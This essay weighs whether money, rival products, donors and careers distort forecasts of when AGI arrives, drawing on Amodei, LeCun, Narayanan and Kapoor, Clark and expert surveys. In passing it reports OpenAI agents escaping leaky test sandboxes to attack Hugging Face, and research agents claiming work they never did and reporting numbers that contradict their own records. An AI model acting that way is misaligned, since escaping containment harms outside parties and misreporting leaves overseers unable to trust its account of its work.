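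In October Sacks had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would class a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit would catch more small companies. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

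This disagreement is a better test of motive than most, because a limit that rises with the technology would answer the objection. If Anthropic opposed such a limit without a good reason, capture would become a more likely explanation. But it could have a good reason, since safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

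Other parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the theory well. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. These rules would mainly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Still, a rule that slows every leading company equally also protects whichever one is ahead, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic.

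Karpf and Sacks both accuse Amodei of writing rules that favour Anthropic, but Karpf wants stronger government enforcement while Sacks wants less regulation. Karpf also distrusts outside evaluators who would work at desks inside the companies. Sacks tells the companies to slow down voluntarily, leave discipline to product liability, and stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His objection to the exemption is reasonable, since rivals who agree to develop AI more slowly are restricting competition whether they do it for safety or for profit. For the same reason, we cannot infer their motive from the request for an exemption.

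Regulatory capture does not require anyone to give a false date, but it does require legislators to feel that they must act soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues directly that they must. Scaling laws are the observed pattern by which AI improves as developers use more computing power. Amodei wrote in June that if they hold for "only a year or two longer", AI equivalent to a country of geniuses is likely, whereas Congress can take several years to act. This argument depends on the date, because Congress would not need to hurry if such AI were 20 years away.

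### A race, and a fund that bets on it

In January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure programme, and said "AGI is coming very, very soon". Hanna and Bender argue that such promises help companies obtain public money and lighter rules. They cite a measure the House of Representatives passed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

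Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027 and that "the free world's very survival" depended on reaching superintelligence before China. He was raising money at the time for an investment fund based on that forecast. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, that a claim with such high stakes and such a clear incentive behind it needed intense scrutiny. Leaders who think they have three years to win a contest for survival can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories, whereas an extra decade would leave time for safety research and diplomacy.

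Kannegieter found two of the signs of inflation described earlier. Aschenbrenner conceded that "the error bars are large", but his headline claims were much more definite, such as that superintelligence would exist by the end of the decade. He also treated evidence unevenly. Kannegieter considered AI's tendency to invent facts a major obstacle to automating research, yet the word "hallucination" appeared only once in Aschenbrenner's 165 pages. Kannegieter also raised Taylor's problem of secrecy, arguing that laboratories should publish any hidden breakthroughs that answered these doubts and that, until they did, readers should treat the gaps in the argument as real.

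These criticisms of the presentation still hold, but the technical ones have held up poorly. Kannegieter wrote that large language models cannot reason, and noted that the best score on a set of abstract puzzles was 43%, against a human average of 84%. By June 2026, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. The fund was a good reason to check Aschenbrenner's argument. The forecast of AGI by 2027 may still fail, but a reader who dismissed it because of the fund would have been less prepared for the next two years than one who took it seriously.

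People normally invoke an AI race to argue for going faster. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the United States should keep its restrictions on exports to China, but also that American companies should slow down. The export restrictions benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. The call to slow American companies is harder to explain as a bid for government support.

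### The same warnings, before the companies

Alexander rejects all of these theories as "clearly false" for three reasons. First, experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, including many academics who have answered surveys. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both warn of catastrophe. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried. If owning an AI company were enough to make someone give such warnings, we would expect them to come from LeCun rather than from Hinton and Bengio.

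Alexander's second reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed at length with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and others the danger that superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei expressed hope in an interview that AI organisations could be made to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

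This history is strong evidence against the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares. It also weakens the capture theory, because the 2017 proposal resembles the plans of 2026 and came four years before Anthropic existed. But it doesn't rule out a selection effect. People who already believed that AI would be enormously powerful were the most likely to found companies to build it, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond their original beliefs.

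Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites regulation, lawsuits and hostility. This is a good argument against a deliberate plan, though it is less decisive now that investors have paid $81.3 billion in a listing despite the warnings. It doesn't count against motivated reasoning, which needs no plan. Karpf, one of Amodei's sharper critics, already accepts that Amodei is sincere.

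The reply also concerns danger more than dates. Someone could have believed since 2013 that superintelligence would be dangerous and still have let a company's needs shift their forecast earlier since 2021. Alexander's evidence about 2013 and 2017 would be the same in that case. To defend the dates in the same way, we would need to know what the leaders predicted before they had companies, and whether their forecasts have since moved earlier by more than those of outsiders who saw the same progress.

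Agreement among independent experts has the same limit. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043). Amodei's estimate of a "year or two", made in June 2026, means 2027 or 2028, at or before the early end of that range. The comparison is rough because they were describing somewhat different events, and Hinton spoke three years earlier, before much of the recent progress. But it shows that two people can agree about the danger while one expects far less time to prepare for it.

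### Safety organisations

Charities that warn about AI have no shares or software to sell, so critics point to their reliance on donors. MIRI has paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, about $235,000. Critics argue that if the two announced that AI was unlikely to cause human extinction, donations would stop and their unusual expertise would be worth little elsewhere. If they are right, we would expect a safety organisation to be slow to report good news. We would also expect it to predict danger soon enough to feel urgent, and preferably too far away to be disproved next year, though the argument doesn't imply a particular date.

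The argument about careers is weak for staff who could earn more in industry. Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, probably could, and a safety researcher at OpenAI might start on $310,000 or more, plus shares. The argument is stronger for many people in policy or communications, whose realistic alternative is other charitable work, which usually pays much less. A co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up automation, called the claim that money influences Yudkowsky's views on AI risk "very weak". That judgement carries some weight because someone who opposes MIRI's proposals would gain from the accusation.

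One donor tried to remove the incentive by giving Yudkowsky a large amount of cryptocurrency, which Yudkowsky says was partly meant to make him feel free to change his mind. He also points out that he has changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job: in 2001, when he realised that making AI safe might be a problem in itself, and in the early 2020s, when he decided that technical research would not solve it in time. But he became more alarmed both times. The changes show that donors will keep supporting an organisation that becomes more worried, but not whether they would support one that becomes less worried.

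Status may be a stronger motive to exaggerate than salary. Think tanks and universities sell advice, and their advice is more valuable when a technology has great promise and danger. Someone who has warned about AI for 20 years would also lose reputation if the danger turned out to be small. But these rewards depend on AI being important, so they apply to optimists as well as to people who expect disaster.

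Hiring also creates a selection effect, since people who already have short timelines are the most likely to apply. If selection explains the staff's views, they should have held them before they were hired, whereas pressure from donors or colleagues should shorten their timelines after they join.

The accusation that safety organisations exaggerate urgency is weakest when applied to their predicted dates. Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed people in the field, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects superintelligence. This makes it hard to accuse him of exaggerating how soon it will arrive, although it also means that his warning can't be proved wrong by a date passing. If donors have distorted any of MIRI's claims, they are more likely to have distorted the probability of disaster than the date.

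Evaluators such as METR are in a different position, because their work depends on access to the companies' models. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf adds that an evaluator who sits beside company employees and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job at the company. If these critics are right, an evaluator has good reason to avoid embarrassing the company, and the most embarrassing findings would often be the alarming ones.

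## The view that skeptics and some companies understate it

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to play down fast progress. Academics, founders with rival techniques, officials and the AI companies themselves can also gain when AGI looks distant. They gain in different ways, and some can do so without predicting a late date.

### Fear of another AI winter

Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised more than they could deliver. Anyone who lost grants or students in these "AI winters" has a reason to keep expectations low. An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described AI as a continuation of long-standing efforts to automate tasks. Its author hoped this plainer account would dampen the field's "self-destructive cycles of hype and disappointment". In December 2018, both Geoffrey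 Hinton and Demis Hassabis said publicly that AGI was nowhere close.

If fear of an AI winter explains these cautious statements, they should come mostly from people who depend on grants, and those people should sound more cautious in public than among colleagues. Hassabis doesn't fit this explanation well, because he ran a laboratory whose stated aim was AGI, and predicting a nearer date would have made it look better. In 2023, Hinton changed his forecast to a much earlier date, which someone protecting a reputation for caution would be slow to do. Researchers can also correct an excited press report without understating anything.

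### LeCun's bet on another technique

Yann LeCun has a more direct commercial interest in doubting today's AI. He left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which develops "world models". These predict what will happen if a system takes a given action, so the system can compare actions before choosing one. LeCun wants to train them on video and other sensor data as well as text. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, and its investors' bet will look better if large language models (LLMs) stall.

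Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun on the hundreds of billions of dollars investors have bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence: "It's complete BS." In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said LLMs could pass the bar exam and write code but were "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as industrial video. He cited the lack of household robots as evidence.

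Given LeCun's financial interest, we would expect him to be pessimistic about LLMs and optimistic about world models. He is pessimistic about LLMs, but he told the Brown audience that "at the very best" we might be convinced within five years that we were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. A founder who wanted to excite investors would promise more. A long timeline protects AMI Labs from being judged early, but it also means investors must wait, so he seems to be stating what he believes more than promoting his company.

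LeCun also held this view before he had a company to promote. According to Fortune (2025), he argued on a podcast earlier in 2025 that making LLMs larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He was then at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs. Alexander defends Amodei's warnings in the same way, and anyone who accepts that defence for Amodei should accept it for LeCun. A selection effect remains possible in both cases. LeCun's claim is also narrower than it sounds, because if an LLM reached human level with the help of other training methods, he could still say that scaling alone had not done it.

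LeCun dismisses the danger as much as he does the dates. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face because their sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", which also describes LeCun, as the founder of a rival company. But he called the warnings from Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". LeCun would gain by accusing his competitors of using fear to sell their products, so his view that the fear hurts them deserves some weight.

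Skeptics can doubt that AI is dangerous and still expect advanced AI soon. In *Some of All Fears*, the commentator Sharp (2026) mocks the laboratories' warnings, recalling that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, an early text generator, was too dangerous to release. Yet Sharp is sure that some version of self-improving AI "will exist soon if it doesn't already".

### Officials, investors and chip makers

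Officials who oppose regulation benefit when legislators feel no urgency. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", Forlini reports. Existing liability law may be enough if the agents attacked because one company managed them badly, but Congress has a stronger reason to act if they attacked because AI models in general are becoming harder to contain. An official who dislikes regulation therefore has a motive to blame management, though someone who simply thought OpenAI was careless would blame it too. We can't tell from one remark which explanation is right. If the same official blamed local management for one incident after another at different companies, that would be stronger evidence of a motive.

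Investors' interests depend on what they own. Investors in companies that train LLMs gain from short AI timelines, while AMI Labs' investors gain if LLMs fail. Investors in small AI companies gain if governments don't pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Chip makers have little reason to predict that powerful AI is far off, because customers who expect it soon will buy more chips. But they benefit if governments think exporting those chips is harmless. We would therefore expect a chip maker to sound excited about what AI can do while playing down the harm it could cause. An observer who looked only for late predicted dates would miss this kind of understatement.

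### "AI as Normal Technology"

Many skeptics have no AI product to sell, and their public arguments rest on technical obstacles and slow adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an influential version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean trivial. They argue that inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. The largest economic and social effects would therefore take decades, even if AI became far more advanced. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities, and they describe the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent.

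Narayanan and Kapoor have a reputation at stake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called their essay "AI as Normal Technology" the most influential thing either had done, renamed their newsletter after it and announced a book for 2027. In November 2026 they helped launch STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows AI's effects on society. If these stakes influence them, we would expect them to be slow to admit rapid progress and quick to welcome signs of a slowdown.

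Narayanan and Kapoor have behaved better than that. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 drew new readers to their essay in 2025, they told those readers that a single product release was a poor reason to change their minds. They had also helped create CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that one of the benchmark's authors declared it solved in December 2025, after a model scored 95.5%.

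*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says the essay is popular mainly because "people would like it to be true". That may explain why people share the essay, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

Their latest statement gives more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to "continue improving quickly". Their research agenda begins with how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

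Recent results contradict any hope that invention itself would be slow. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by spring 2026. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where a program can always tell who won and so can improve by playing millions of games. Some AI research is like chess in that a program can measure the result. One example is making a small language model train faster. Clark reports that the average speed-up Anthropic's models achieved on this task rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

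The argument has held up better for work that nobody can check automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments, and the papers' original authors then graded what it wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half the money. When reviewers found a flaw in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.

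Kapoor and Narayanan helped run this experiment, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. Two papers are also a very small sample. But other researchers found similar weaknesses. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one people had recently invented, and the best attempts achieved 15% of its gains. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None met all the conditions scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

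That last result partly supports Kannegieter, who warned in 2024 that an AI researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the results may not hold for long.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas". But he thinks AI research rarely needs them, because researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is already good at this kind of engineering. So Clark and the two Princeton skeptics agree about much of what AI could do in mid-2026, although he has shares in an AI company and they don't. They disagree about how much of AI research is engineering, which further experiments can help settle, regardless of anyone's motives.

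The argument that adoption will be slow has held up best. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

Slow adoption is much less reassuring about AI companies themselves. Clark reports that most people he meets at the leading laboratories already write code entirely through AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Cautious hospitals and law firms will delay many of AI's benefits and job losses, but not the dangers that arise while companies develop it.

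### When a company gains by looking slow

Rapid progress can create obligations for an AI company. Several companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach stated levels of ability, and legislators may require more. A company that wanted to avoid these obligations would probably describe its progress more modestly in safety documents than in advertising.

In July, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, never mentions this. Different staff may have written the two documents, and the card does not deny that the model helped. But help with training another model is direct evidence of how much AI can speed up its own development, and readers concerned with safety needed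 that evidence more than customers did. The evaluator METR has separately said that an Anthropic risk report understated how much progress had accelerated.

Modest statements can also be accurate. In November, OpenAI said that agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This reassurance would suit a company that wanted to avoid new rules, but it also fits OpenAI's own figures, which show that the agents failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task.

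Clark's writing shows how one company can face pressure both to exaggerate and to understate. In March 2025, a month after Amodei forecast with near certainty that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, Clark wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* that he wanted to be "more forthright as an individual" about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term. By his own account, he had been saying less than he believed.

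He explained why he hesitated. Until then he had recommended measures that would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040, such as independent testing organisations and better economic data. Earlier dates might justify compulsory testing before release, much stricter security at laboratories, or dramatic public demonstrations of misuse. If the dates were wrong, the testing and security would have slowed progress for nothing. The demonstrations might make him look alarmist, and people would take later warnings less seriously.

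Some readers accused Clark of arguing against regulation. Compulsory tests would have taken Anthropic time and money, so his doubts suited the company. But he also wrote that his existing recommendations would "almost certainly not" be enough if the early dates were right, which makes it more likely that he was coming to favor stronger measures than looking for reasons to avoid them.

In May 2026 Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The next month he said that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to understand such self-improvement early, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). His date had barely moved from his earlier forecast, since the presidential term ends in January 2029, weeks after his new deadline, although the two forecasts describe somewhat different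 events. He had become much more open about his forecast, however. He credited public evidence, and the test results he listed were good reasons for confidence. Anthropic also sold shares to the public six months later, so by then he had stronger evidence and a stronger commercial reason to speak.

### One speaker, several audiences

The same person can therefore have reason to make AI seem close to one audience and distant to another. The table shows which claims each audience's reaction would encourage from two kinds of speaker.

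| Audience | A company that trains large language models | A founder with a rival technique |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Progress is rapid and we are ahead | Language models will stall, and our approach will eventually work |
| Regulators | AGI is close, if the company wants new laws or help against foreign rivals; our models are still limited, if a higher ability would bring new duties | Nothing is close enough to justify rules that would burden a startup |
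| Recruits | The next few years will be decisive, so join now | The most important problems are still unsolved |
| Courts | Nobody could have foreseen this harm, or we warned everyone about it, depending on who is suing | Much the same, once the company has products that could cause harm |

LeCun's remarks to students fit the table. At Brown, he told them that demand for PhDs was growing and that research was becoming more crucial to the economy. That message would help AMI Labs hire, but he is also a professor and would probably say it anyway.

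Frightening messages can attract some recruits and repel others. Forlini describes a viral post in which Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, claimed that employees "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some staff at leading laboratories have taken time off because their work distressed them. A company could hardly persuade these employees that AGI is far away, but it might want to sound calmer when hiring engineers who don't share their fears.

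Lawsuits can punish a company for warning too much or too little. People injured by AI often have to show that its maker could have foreseen the harm, and the company's public warnings help them do so. Shareholders who lose money may instead complain that the company hid a risk it knew about. The warning of existential risks in Anthropic's prospectus gives the company some protection against shareholders but could help an injured person's case. A cautious lawyer would prefer the company to mention many possible dangers without giving a probability or date for any.

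Comparing what a speaker tells different audiences can reveal these pressures, as long as the statements concern the same event and come from about the same time. OpenAI's advertisement and system card meet both conditions. Amodei's forecast and Clark's essay make a weaker comparison because the two colleagues may simply disagree.

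## The view that motives explain little, and what surveys show

Almost everyone who talks about AI timelines has a motive that somebody else has pointed out. Amodei has shares, LeCun has a rival technique, Narayanan and Kapoor have a book on the way, and Yudkowsky has donors. Some people conclude that motives explain very little, because if everyone has one, the accusations cancel out and only the evidence about AI should count. Alexander doesn't go this far. When he replies to the critics that the same warnings came before the companies, he still treats motives as worth investigating.

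The argument depends on how easily anyone can reverse an accusation about motives. A critic might say that AI companies exaggerate danger because a frightening technology sounds valuable. Someone else can answer that the companies have every reason to play danger down, since they would rather be admired for a wonderful invention than feared for risking human extinction. Whatever the companies had said, someone could have used one of these motives to explain it. Critics could just as easily accuse climate scientists or people who study nuclear war of inflating a threat for money and status.

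The same problem arises with individuals. Someone who has warned about AI for years may want to be proved right and to stay loyal to friends who share the worry. But many of these people also love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases that might kill their families, so they have a reason to welcome any argument that AI is safe to build. We can't work out which motive is stronger just by knowing that someone has both.

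This is a good reason to reject an accusation that only names a motive. But opposite interests don't cancel out neatly. In 1960 the Air Force gained from a high count of Soviet missiles and the Army and Navy from a low one. The midpoint of their estimates was 125 launchers, but the true number was four. An accusation that specifies an audience is also harder to reuse to explain the opposite claim. A company raising money to build AGI gains if investors expect it soon, so nobody would blame fundraising if the company told them to expect it in 2060.

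Looking only at the evidence is also difficult when the evidence is secret or too technical to check. A patient whose surgeon recommends an operation usually can't interpret the scan, but can ask a doctor who won't earn anything from operating. The surgeon's motive gives the patient a reason to get this independent check, and thinking about motives helps the patient decide whom to ask. The patient can do this without assuming that the surgeon is lying or guessing how biased the surgeon might be.

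Whether motives matter much in practice is partly a factual question. If they do, people's estimates should follow their interests, and researchers can test this with surveys.

### Why insiders might expect AI sooner

Employees of AI companies might expect faster progress than outsiders for at least three reasons. Pressure from money, colleagues or loyalty may change their views after they join. They may have joined because they already expected AGI soon (a selection effect). Or they may have better information, because they see unreleased models and internal test results. All three would produce the same gap in a single survey, but the patterns over time and within a company should differ.

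| | Pressure | Selection | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people join | Their dates move earlier, even without new results | Their dates were already early | Their dates move once they see internal results |
| When people leave | Their dates drift later | Little changes | Little changes until their knowledge is out of date |
| When internal results become public | The gap remains | Most of the gap remains | Outsiders move towards insiders |
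| Who inside has the earliest dates | People with the most to gain | People who joined because of their beliefs about AI | People closest to the newest models |

Better information could also make insiders expect AGI later, if they see failures that companies don't publicise. The three explanations can all be true of the same company.

### Company staff and everyone else

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults in *The AI expectations gap*, a research note published by the company. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own work.

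Some of the gap may come from experience with AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. People who have seen AI do most of a job have a sensible reason to expect more of it. But these are the staff's own estimates, and METR's measurements of other programmers found much smaller savings than Anthropic's employees reported in April. A fairer comparison would be with programmers elsewhere who use the same tools for similar work. If they expected progress almost as fast as Anthropic's staff do, experience would explain most of the gap. If they didn't, pressure or selection would be more likely explanations.

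Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar among staff and the public. Staff who only wanted to make their employer look good would probably have predicted very capable AI and few job losses. The finding is therefore slight evidence against a wish to flatter the company, but not against a sincere bias about how fast AI will improve.

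University researchers were also more skeptical than company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The paper draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Berkeley and Princeton. The difference fits all three explanations, and 25 people are too few to say much about either group. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

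Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers whose organisers found "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". They contrasted these researchers with the company leaders, evangelists and self-proclaimed experts who dominate public debate. If the organisers are right, people who sell AI and people who study it should not be treated as one group of insiders.

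Sarma and colleagues describe disagreement inside organisations, which is the best evidence for the view that motives explain little. Employees of the same organisation can't differ because of their employer's interests, since they all have the same employer. But pressure could still move all of them in the same direction. Three employees who would otherwise have said 2032, 2037 and 2047 might say 2029, 2034 and 2044, and disagree exactly as much as before.

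### Researchers and forecasters with less at stake

The longest series of surveys covers people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, many of whom don't work for companies that sell AI. The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys in the series. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

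ChatGPT was released in the fourteen months between those surveys and was important new evidence. Investment also surged, which gave many researchers a new reason to want AGI to be near. Either the evidence or the motive could explain the shift. A change in who answered may also have contributed, since AI Impacts notes that the 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two.

AI Impacts' 2024 survey is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The dates from all these surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had seen only much weaker models than today's. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same event in a different way can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, with no motive involved.

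*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys, which put the same questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They make a useful comparison because most of them have no career in AI to protect.

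The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth round of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2040. The dates also assume that this agreement comes before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of that 80%. They gave 2065 as the date by which the chance would reach three-quarters of the 80%, or 60%, so it reaches 50% between those dates, in the late 2050s.

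The table gives the groups' answers to two other questions. The scale of AI's impact runs up to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date by which AI will probably complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
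| Expected impact of AI by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

If their careers led experts to give early dates, we would expect their dates to be earlier than the superforecasters', but they were slightly later. This counts against a strong career bias towards early dates among experts as a whole. However, the panel mixes industry leaders with academics and economists, so opposite pressures on different experts could cancel out in the average. Superforecasters may be biased too, since Hoga and Lehmann found that practised forecasters lean towards events that could prove them right early.

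The changes over time are more informative. In nine months the gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, mostly because the superforecasters changed their answers. The impact scores compare people who answered both times, so newcomers can't have caused the shift. In a 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, superforecasters gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050. Superforecasters' 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047, though the definitions and the people differed. Outsiders with little to gain have moved towards the insiders' view as evidence became public, as we would expect if the insiders had known something. The general public's view has hardly changed, perhaps because most people don't follow the evidence as closely.

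Surveys can also mislead without anyone intending it. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could answer 23% because they were certain that only 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and so see no chance that most of the panel would. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report.

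### Optimists join first

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an analysis of much older predictions, describes selection in two steps. Optimists about technology are more likely to take up AI research, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. Suppose 100 people know the same amount about AI, and the ten who predict the earliest dates enter the field. Their average prediction will be much too early, while the average of the other 90 will be only slightly too late.

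This matters because some groups are more likely than others to make predictions in public. In the collection that AI Impacts studied, 29 of the 41 predictions made since 2000 came from AI or AGI researchers, and 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at one of those groups. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did.

AI Impacts treated those two decades as roughly the most that selection could explain, and acknowledged that the AGI researchers might have known more. But the effect of selection could be larger than the gap if the researchers' expertise should have made them expect a later date. An optimistic group could also be right, since the people who stayed out of the field may have been too pessimistic.

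Selection can produce large differences in estimates even when no money is involved. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% before the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. Selection could skew timeline estimates in the same way. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, far earlier than the expert panel's.

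### Eight weeks of argument

If disagreement came mainly from missing information, people who shared their evidence and reasoning should move closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who doubted it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

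They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

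Even the small changes in the estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock either.

The groups agreed almost perfectly that very capable AI would arrive this century, but one group's date for when it would take over from people was 2045 and the other's was 2450. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. People could hold these general beliefs about how the world works without any stake in AI. Someone who heard only the dates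 might suspect bad faith where there was an honest difference in assumptions.

The skeptics weren't trying to reassure anyone. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Their figures were also anonymous in the published report, so they had less reason to protect a public reputation.

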